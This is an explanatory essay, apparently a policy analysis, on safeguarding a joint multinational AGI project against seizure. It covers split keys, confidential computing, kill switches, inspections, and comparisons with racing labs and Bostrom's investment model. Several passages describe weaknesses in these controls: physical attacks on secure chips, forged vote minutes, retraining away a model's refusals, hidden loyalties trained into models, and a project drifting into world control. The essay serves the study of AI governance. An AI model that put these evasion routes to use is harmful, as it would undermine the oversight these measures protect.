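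Shamir's paper opens with the same problem, using physical locks. If any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, but no five, the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist must carry 252 keys. With the same threshold of six, nine founders would need 126 locks and 56 keys each, whereas the polynomial requires each founder to keep only one number.

However, giving every founder equal points would not match the project's votes. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders out of nine, 28 leave out the United States, so its partners could unlock a model without American consent, even though they could not pass a major decision without it. Shamir's method can fix this by giving some holders more points than others. If the United States held four points, every other founder held one, and unlocking took nine, the United States would need five partners, and the other eight founders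 together would be one point short.

Splitting the key does little against the contractor. Its staff create the weights, so they have them in readable form before anyone encrypts them.

### The weights have to be readable where the model runs

A split key protects stored copies of a model, but running the model normally puts its weights in memory unencrypted, where anyone with enough control over the machine can read them. If six founders unlock a model to run it, a host that later seizes the data centre may not need their keys.

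Chipmakers sell a partial remedy called confidential computing. The processor encrypts its memory with keys the machine's operator never sees. It also signs a report of the software it has loaded, so an official in Tokyo could check that a data centre in Texas had started the agreed program. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran AI models on eight Nvidia B200 chips with this protection on and off. With good settings, it slowed the models' answers by 1% to 3% and training by 10% to 13%. But they tested only one machine, whereas frontier training needs many thousands of chips, and they did not examine whether an attacker could break the protection.

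Confidential computing suits a company that rents computers from a cloud provider it does not fully trust. It suits a joint project less well, for reasons that Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, set out for one widely used version:

- The design assumes that whoever physically holds the running machine will not attack the chips with specialist equipment. A host state could do exactly that, and researchers have already demonstrated practical attacks of this kind.
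- Users have to trust the chipmaker. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so an American host could order them to help it.
- Nothing guarantees that the machine stays on. The host could always deny the model to everyone else by cutting the power.

The weights could also stay split while the model runs. Cryptographic methods can compute on pieces of data without anyone combining them, but they are extremely slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), one such system took about five minutes to produce each token with a seven-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. The system's guarantee also holds only if participants follow the agreed procedure, which a host trying to seize control would not do.

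*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster method. Each participant runs only some of the model's layers, and participants with neighbouring layers keep scrambling their weights in ways that cancel out. The model works as before, but pieces collected at different times do not fit together. Scrambling every 30 seconds slowed a model's answers by only 3%.

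They tested language models with about a billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than frontier models, and they assume that an attacker controls a very small share of the computing power, whereas the host would have half. In their tests, retraining mismatched pieces into a working model took at least 60% as much data as training from scratch. That would be too much for a volunteer with a few chips, but a state with half of an AGI project's hardware could probably do it.

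### Kill switches

MacAskill wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If a switch relied on receiving a "stop" message, the host could easily defeat it by cutting the cable. A better switch would shut a data centre down unless permission to keep running was renewed regularly.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes such a design. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across each chip, and each block has an allowance that the chip's work uses up. If the allowance runs out before a new signed licence arrives, the blocks make the chip fail. A milder scheme would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed. The founders could issue the licences jointly, perhaps once a day, so a host that seized the data centres could run them for a day at most.

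That might be long enough to copy the weights onto other chips. A kill switch on the project's hardware would not disable the many American chips that now do commercial work, so it is useful only if the weights are also hard to extract.

#### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari rated the maturity of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. These five bear most directly on a seizure:

| Mechanism | What it could do | Ansari's rating |
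|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Reveal preparations for a seizure | Deployable now |
| Software that checks a chip's location | Show that chips have moved | Near-term |
| Hardware proof of what a data centre is running | Reveal a change of software | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches inside chips | Stop seized chips | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only after several governments sign | Stop the host from building a successor | Speculative, with no prototype |

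The protections that would be most effective against a host are therefore the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in April 2026, the hardware would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. A joint project might have it several years sooner by installing the new chips in its own data centres as soon as they existed.

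Some of this technology has since advanced. Ansari reported that confidential computing on Nvidia's older chips did not yet work across several of them at once, but two months later Asad and Grunseid were testing it on eight. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic member of Congress, said in November that Nvidia had privately told him it could track its chips' locations. Nvidia put nothing in writing, and its trade association had called the idea "potentially infeasible". Location tracking is a defence against smuggling, but it would not stop a host from seizing a data centre and using the chips where they are.

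A device that recorded all the data entering and leaving a data centre could warn members that someone was copying the weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes one and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration unit in a few months.

#### Should one member be able to stop everything?

If any founder can stop the project, the host has to win over or disable all eight of the others. The price is a greater risk of stopping it by mistake. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance each year of doing so for a bad reason, such as a false alarm, a stolen key or a quarrel about trade. The chance that at least one of them does is:

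1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6% a year

The risk is about 60% over five years. If four founders had to act together and their mistakes were independent, it would fall to roughly 1 in 50,000 a year. The host would then need to win over only five partners, the same number it needs for a major decision. Shamir warned in 1979 that giving every member a veto "can paralyze" a group, and recommended choosing the threshold so that a large enough minority can block.

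A single switch also gives its holder bargaining power, since a government could threaten to use it unless the others gave way on an unrelated issue such as fishing rights. The damage from a shutdown would grow as hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on the model. One compromise is to let any founder pause the project for a few days but require four to extend the pause. That might be long enough to inspect a data centre, but a founder that paused the project too often would soon lose the others' patience.

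MacAskill concedes that the United States might reject kill switches entirely. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight partners could together destroy about 22% of the chips, or less than 3% each on average. A false alarm would then do little harm, but the threat of destruction would not do much to deter a host either.

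### Training the model to refuse

MacAskill's draft treaty requires rules that would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If developers succeeded in building such an AI, it would refuse to help the host even if the host had the data centres, the weights and the chips, and it would likewise refuse to help a contractor's chief executive.

The model would need a way to identify whom to obey instead. In a seized data centre, the host would control all of the model's inputs and could supply forged minutes of a vote that never took place. Founders could sign their decisions cryptographically so that the model could verify them, but the host might change the software that checks the signatures.

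The host could also retrain the model to remove its objections. This takes time and skilled staff, some of whom might refuse or warn the other members. Retraining is much easier if the host already has an older model that is good at AI research and lacks those objections.

Secret disloyalty by insiders is harder to deal with because nothing visible happens. Hadshar and Davidson note in their Forethought paper that a single project leaves fewer independent experts with the skill to find and expose a hidden loyalty. Members could reduce that problem by paying for their own testing teams with full access to the weights and training records, though each team could also leak them.

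### Chip supplies, time limits and inspectors

If a host got through the first four steps, its partners would have to punish it for keeping the model. Some could do this by withholding supplies. South Korea could probably act fastest, because new AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and two of the three main producers are Korean. A Dutch ban on selling chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect, since existing factories already have theirs. Taiwan, as the main chipmaker, could also cut off supplies, but it would not be a founder and might not want to risk losing American protection against China.

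MacAskill lists other threats that might persuade the United States to join a project, and partners could make the same threats against a host that broke the treaty. They could ban their citizens from working on American AI or close their markets to it. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, which would be very dangerous against a nuclear power.

A supply cutoff works slowly. If the project had been doubling its hardware every year, a host that lost all new chips would have half its planned hardware after one year and a quarter after two. That is a serious loss if progress depends on hardware. But if AGI could improve its own software a hundredfold in the meantime, the cutoff would come too late. MacAskill now thinks it more likely that these software gains would be fairly modest, which would give chip suppliers more time. This change of view has also made him more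 hesitant about whether an international project is desirable.

A time limit on the treaty guarantees smaller members a chance to renegotiate the host's majority. It can't restrain a host that has already stopped obeying the treaty, and it might even encourage a host to break it, since a government that expects to lose its majority in 2045 has a reason to act in 2044. Changing the voting shares gradually would avoid creating a single deadline.

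Belfield proposes inspection by a separate International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear sites. Countries could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. Inspectors who did not work for the project would be less likely to overlook its leaders' misconduct, and if the host expelled them, that would warn its partners. But Ansari points out that inspections take a lot of labour and are not continuous, and the project might be able to change a model's training between two visits.

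### Can a powerful project simply ignore its checks?

Hadshar and Davidson say that a monopoly's promise to share its models is "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". Every check on a single project has the same weakness. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and they had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

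They add a reason why the overseers might not want to enforce the checks. The American president has limited attention, so if several companies are building AGI, the president's staff can work closely with only some of them. If there is only one project, it and the government are likely to become closely entangled, and each loses some of its ability to restrain the other.

Split keys and off-switches are meant to answer this objection by replacing promises with physical obstacles. A host that quickly repudiates a treaty still cannot guess a founder's part of a key. With 2026 hardware, though, these obstacles would mainly delay the host. The delay is useful only if the partners are willing to act during it, so the safeguards still depend partly on politics.

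### Can several governments restrain one another?

MacAskill gives two reasons for expecting a coalition of democracies to be safer than one democracy alone. First, each government fears that another will take over, so each will insist on checks when negotiating the treaty. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be a dictator than a leader picked at random.

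Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power. If a single government were in charge of AGI, the risk would be 10%, whereas the chance that at least five of the nine leaders want to seize power is only about 0.09%.

That second figure applies only if decisions follow the median leader. In MacAskill's plan, the United States makes ordinary decisions alone and has half of the hardware, so a seizure of power would require only one would-be dictator, in Washington, rather than five. The risk would still start at 10%, and the safeguards would have to reduce it. Democratic leaders can also influence one another, and a political mood that brings an authoritarian to power in one country may do the same in its allies.

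The argument is stronger against the contractor and the project's leaders. They would have to deceive nine governments with separate intelligence agencies, and any one of those governments could raise the alarm if it became suspicious.

### Could the project become a world government?

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first AGI project might end up governing the world without anyone having planned it. The argument has four steps:

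1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AI follows. The obvious choice is to give its own governing board the final word.
2. If AI then improves very quickly, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the board controls that too.
3. With such a lead, the project could automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
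4. What happens next is up to the project. It might hand power back, but only if it chose to.

Forethought calls this scenario speculative. Bottlenecks might slow AI progress or competitors might catch up, and then no project would gain so large a lead. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project can do without outsiders. A private company is the least likely to gain such a lead, since its government could intervene.

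Forethought prefers a project run by several democracies under temporary rules, partly because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. It recommends fixed voting power for a similar purpose. AGI might make it possible to create huge numbers of digital citizens, and if votes followed population, the country that created them fastest could take over.

It also defends leaving most of the world out of the government. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. Forethought adds that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. But that last step covers more than seven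 billion people, who might reasonably object to having their exclusion measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought would offer outsiders benefits and promises, partly to keep frightened governments from stealing the weights or attacking the data centres.

If one country runs the project alone, other countries could demand a copy of the model's weights by threatening war or threatening to cut off chip components. A broad coalition is harder to threaten because it has more military power and may include the whole supply chain. Adding members therefore creates more checks inside the project but weakens the checks from outside. If the internal checks failed, few countries could do much about it.

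Such a rapid rise would also mean that the members' own safeguards could work only early on. A chip embargo would not stop a project that can make its own chips, and inspectors may not understand a system far more intelligent than they are. Founders who suspected a seizure would have to stop the project early, when their evidence was weakest and the model still looked most useful.

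## Does a joint project concentrate power more than a race won by one national lab?

A joint monopoly concentrates capability about as much as a race won by one national lab, but it spreads authority more widely if its safeguards hold. A race could also end with several companies keeping pace with one another, and a joint monopoly concentrates capability far more than that. People who disagree about joint projects are often comparing them with different alternatives.

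### Five arrangements compared

In the table, a "single national project" means that one government has merged its country's leading labs, while other countries may go on building their own AI.

| Arrangement | Capability | Decision authority | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several regulated companies | Spread: no company is far ahead of the rest. | Partly shared: each company decides about its own models, but a regulator can overrule all of them. | Wide: the companies compete for customers within the regulator's limits. |
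| Race under way | Spread: rivals are still close enough to catch up. | Split between builders but narrow within each, because speed and secrecy shut people out. | Wide for ordinary models, but builders may keep dangerous or strategically useful ones in-house. |
| Single winner | Concentrated: no rival can match its AI. | Very concentrated: the lab's leaders or its government decide. | Uncertain: no competitor forces it to sell its best model. |
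| Single national project | Concentrated within the country, though foreign rivals may remain. | Concentrated in one government, which courts and legislators may still restrain. | Probably narrow: it has no domestic competitor and strong security reasons to hold models back. |
| Joint monopoly | Concentrated: the members have banned all other frontier training. | Shared on major decisions if the safeguards hold, but the host may control the rest. | Uncertain: a treaty can promise access, but no competitor makes the project provide it. |

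If several companies would otherwise have survived, the joint monopoly removes every other builder that could expose its mistakes or offer customers an alternative. Its members gain a formal say but give up the option of going elsewhere.

The table also assumes everyone obeys the ban on outside training. If nine democracies signed the treaty and China kept building, there would be two builders, and the joint project would be in a race.

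### Hadshar and Davidson against MacAskill

In a paper for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson compare one Western AGI project with several, treating Western development as mainly American. They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They argue more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

A merger would have to bring large benefits to make up for the concentration of power, and they doubt that it would. Supporters hope that pooling American chips would lengthen the lead over China. A longer lead could make the race less intense, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. If the lead is six months and pooling adds three, the project could pause for up to nine months before China caught up.

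But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American weights, or even blockading Taiwan to slow American development. If those steps won back three months, the merger would have gained nothing. It might also be politically hard to pause a project that politicians had promoted as a way to beat China, however long its lead.

The effect on security is just as unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to attack and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to do more against weaker thieves than against China, which has a lot of resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal from the merged project. They think the US government could protect several projects, or require the companies to do it, though they say they are not security experts.

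They also expect regulation to prevent the worst effects of racing between Western labs. Competition can also improve safety by giving labs a reason to publish safety research, which makes them look more responsible than their rivals.

MacAskill considers a different set of alternatives. His paper for Forethought compares an international project, led by democracies, with three other ways to develop AGI:

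| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits any one country's power, has more legitimacy, is more likely to share benefits and might have a longer lead | More bureaucratic, and perhaps harder to keep secure with more countries involved |
| Private companies under regulation | Could reduce racing, leave more time for safety and improve security | Could concentrate power, invite abuse and reduce innovation |
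| A global project led by the United Nations | More feasible, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China |

MacAskill concedes that, compared with regulated companies, a joint project has the drawback that Hadshar and Davidson stress. But he gives more weight to a monopoly's ability to slow down. If nobody else could build AGI, the project could slow down when its AI started to improve very quickly, and he thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be "hugely valuable". He would accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers had more control over when to stop and start.

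His other main aim is to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A purely American project would leave that to American institutions. He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and how unusual such a system would be.

The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. MacAskill commented on a draft of Hadshar and Davidson's paper, and Hadshar helped edit his. Their biggest disagreement is about what would happen without a joint project. Hadshar and Davidson think several labs could continue under reasonably good regulation. *AGI and World Government*, also from Forethought, predicts that if a private company were about to build AGI, its government would step in anyway, hurriedly and without allies. If so, the realistic alternative to a joint project is a national one, and the joint project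 looks better on authority.

Hadshar and Davidson call inevitability "a really strong claim" and are not convinced. The events of 2026 partly support their doubt, because the US government gained a lot of influence over who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without merging the companies. But those models were not AGI, and a government that expected a company to become more powerful than its army might want much more than influence over access.

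They accept that if centralisation is coming, it is better to work on a good version early. Evidence that a merger was unavoidable would therefore move them closer to MacAskill's view. So would evidence that only a single project could keep its weights secure, that regulation could not restrain a race between Western labs, or that China would not speed up in response to a merger.

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% would value extra time much more and might accept more concentrated power to get it. On the other hand, MacAskill's case would be weaker if regulators could make several companies pause together.

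Hadshar and Davidson think the choice between one project and several matters much less than how well either is carried out. Both options depend heavily on the US government, which would have to manage a single project or regulate several. A government too incompetent or too hungry for power to do one well might also fail at the other.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Considering only who holds authority, a joint project is better than a race if a small group is less likely to capture the project than to end up in control after a race. This assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad.

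All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a race has a 40% chance of producing a single winner, and half of all single winners end up under a small group's control. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance someone tries to seize the joint project, and its safeguards fail in 40% of attempts.

- p = 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%
- q = 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%

The joint project does better on these numbers. It would lose its advantage if the safeguards failed in more than two-thirds of attempts, because 30% × 2/3 is also 20%.

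Now suppose that good regulation halves the chance of a single winner, reducing p to 10%. The race then does better than the joint project. Two people who agree about how well the safeguards work could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about regulation.

Nobody knows the real values. The November estimate of a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control can't be used as p, because it also covers scenarios without a race.

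The model also leaves out accidents. If each builder had an independent 3% chance of losing control of its AI, five builders would have a combined risk of 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The 11-point difference between one builder and five is larger than the 8-point difference between p and q in the first example, so it could determine the result of the comparison. But the risks wouldn't be independent, since labs copy each other's methods. Several labs might also find more ways to make AI safe, and one lab's well-behaved AI might help contain another lab's AI that was out of control.

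The larger training runs in MacAskill's plan might bring AGI sooner, leaving courts and legislatures less time to prepare. Bureaucracy might instead slow the project down and give them more time.

Rivals outside the project can also change the result. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an outside country beats the joint project, and that half of those victories leave a small group in control. That adds 12.5 percentage points of risk. The risk of capture then applies only in the other 75% of cases, so it falls from 12% to 9%. The total is 21.5%, slightly higher than the original 20% for a race.

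Finally, the model treats control as all or nothing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possible United States in which elections continue but small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly using biased AI from large technology companies. In this scenario, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. There might never be a coup, so it would be hard to say when a small group had taken control.

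A joint project could also slide into partial control. The host might make all the ordinary decisions, as MacAskill's voting rules would allow, and gradually treat the other members' votes on major decisions as a formality.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment

Authority could also come from owning shares. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI while people, funds and governments around the world invest in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom considers this fairly close to the existing system and offers it as an option to compare with others, without strong confidence that it is best.

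The model doesn't specify how many companies there should be, so capability could be spread across many or concentrated in a few. It changes who owns the companies and, if the shares carry voting rights, who votes on how to run them.

Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone might be able to buy one-vote shares, while the company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, or give the thousand-vote shares to founders. If the company issued a billion one-vote shares and 2 million thousand-vote shares, the holders of the thousand-vote shares would own 0.2% of the company but cast two-thirds of the votes.

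Bostrom would prefer to spread both ownership and votes widely. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows that a company can spread ownership without spreading votes as widely, since its founders kept 50.1% of the vote.

#### Is it fairer than a government project?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare how unequally ownership is spread. It runs from 0 if everyone owns the same amount to 1 if one person owns everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the US government would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing.

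The same method gives a rough score for a joint project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's population, so the score would be about 0.91 if each of their citizens had an equal stake and nobody else had any. That is very close to Bostrom's estimate for share ownership. Neither figure accounts for taxes, which could spread the profits more widely.

Owning shares also doesn't always mean having a say in how a company is run, because people who invest through a fund usually leave the voting to its managers. Three American firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in companies in the S&P 500 share index. Bostrom compares this to voters delegating power to politicians. But most investors choose a fund for its returns and fees, so its managers have a weak mandate to make decisions about AGI.

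#### Would property rights protect foreign investors?

In a later version of his paper, Bostrom argues that American property law might protect foreigners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

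Compensation protects an investor's money better than its say over AI. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the United States had illegally taken the Black Hills, which a treaty had guaranteed to the Sioux. It awarded the Sioux $100 million, but they refused the money because they wanted the land back. A foreign government that lost its votes in an AGI company might likewise want them back rather than be paid for its shares.

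The host can also restrict access without taking anyone's shares, as Washington did in June 2026. Foreign shareholders might have lost money, but their votes in the company could not have overturned a government order.

Bostrom's strongest argument about authority is that the model gives both the company and the government a veto. The company can refuse to deploy an AI it considers too risky, and the government can forbid a deployment that the company wants. A national project has only the government's veto. But two vetoes offer little protection if a head of government and a company's leaders work together. In the November estimates, that is one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

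One reader objected that insiders could use a company to gain influence as well as money, for example by training its AI to favour them. Bostrom replied that government officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, so such abuse is a reason to reject the company model only if it is worse in companies. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because voters can remove a government, while small shareholders usually can't remove founders who control most of the votes.

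### Separate builders with central approval

Hadshar and Davidson suggest leaving several projects in place but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains significantly more capable AI. Capability would stay spread across the projects, and the companies would still compete for customers. The central body would mainly decide whether larger training runs could go ahead.

The body could prevent action but would have little power to initiate it. A government that captured the body could stop other people's projects but would not gain an AGI or a staff able to build one, whereas capturing a joint monopoly would give it both.

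A body that has the power to refuse training runs can still create a winner. Suppose three labs are equally capable, and the body approves one lab's training run in January but makes the others wait until July. If progress is fast, the first lab might gain a lead that the others can't close. The body could reduce this risk by setting the same limit for every lab and raising it for all of them simultaneously.

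It also matters who controls the body. A purely American body would give Britain no more say than it had in June 2026. An international one would need voting rules, and its members would have to decide whether the country that hosts most of the labs could block a punishment or grant exemptions.

Chips that start a training run only after several parties sign could eventually enforce the body's decisions. Since no prototype existed by April 2026, the body would first need licences, inspections and a register of who has the best chips. Belfield thinks the register could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

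A limit based on computing power would still miss gains from better methods, so inspectors would have to test what models can do as well as measure how much computing went into them.

MacAskill's draft treaty lets the joint project approve some large training runs by others. But the project would own a frontier model itself, so it would have a commercial reason to refuse. A separate body that built no models would not have that conflict of interest.

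*AI centralization and the One Ring* describes the single point of control as the core problem with a single project. Having several builders reduces that problem, although a small number of them could collude. Requiring central approval for training brings back a single point of control over training, but separate builders still make the decisions about each finished model.

### Do capability, authority and access merge?

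If AI becomes powerful enough, whoever has the capability might also take the authority and decide who gets access. A treaty dividing these powers among different parties would then matter little.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar argues that AI could concentrate power without a robot army. If AI can do the work of employees, a company with far better AI is like one that has suddenly grown ten or a hundred times larger while its competitors stayed the same size. It can make better plans, offer other organisations attractive deals and turn public opinion against its opponents. Eventually it could control which AI systems people build, how people use them and who gets the benefits.

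Wealth would also become easier to turn into power. Today, a billionaire who wants a million workers has to find, persuade and manage them, but someone who owns enough chips could run more copies of an AI instead.

*AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that a dominant project would be worrying even if it treated others well, because they would depend on its goodwill. People often behave better when they need others who have similar power. The leaders of a project that no longer needed anyone would feel less pressure to behave well.

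A joint project could become so powerful that its members could restrain it only by acting together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers creating one as a way to relax an international ban on dangerous AI development. Countries could continue to restrict the project and use it to balance progress with safety research, but it might become powerful compared with any single country that had signed the agreement.

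The objection is right that formal rules may not keep the three dimensions separate indefinitely. But someone would still have to decide what a dominant project did. If six governments had to agree, authority would be less concentrated than if one chief executive or president could decide alone. The project's internal rules would matter more as it became stronger, because whoever controlled the project would also control what happened to everyone outside it.

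The dimensions might merge at different times under different arrangements. A private company would first have to become strong enough to resist its own government, and in June 2026 Anthropic was far from able to do that. In a national project, the government already controls both the AI and the police, so only its domestic institutions limit its power. In a joint project, the host could combine capability and authority once it could seize the project and withstand its partners' response.

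If several builders were equally strong, none could easily ignore the others. That is a good reason to prefer them to a joint monopoly, if they can remain equally strong without causing a catastrophe. If the builders can't, members of a joint project would need to secure their votes and install the safeguards before the project had a decisive lead, while they could still refuse to supply its chips.
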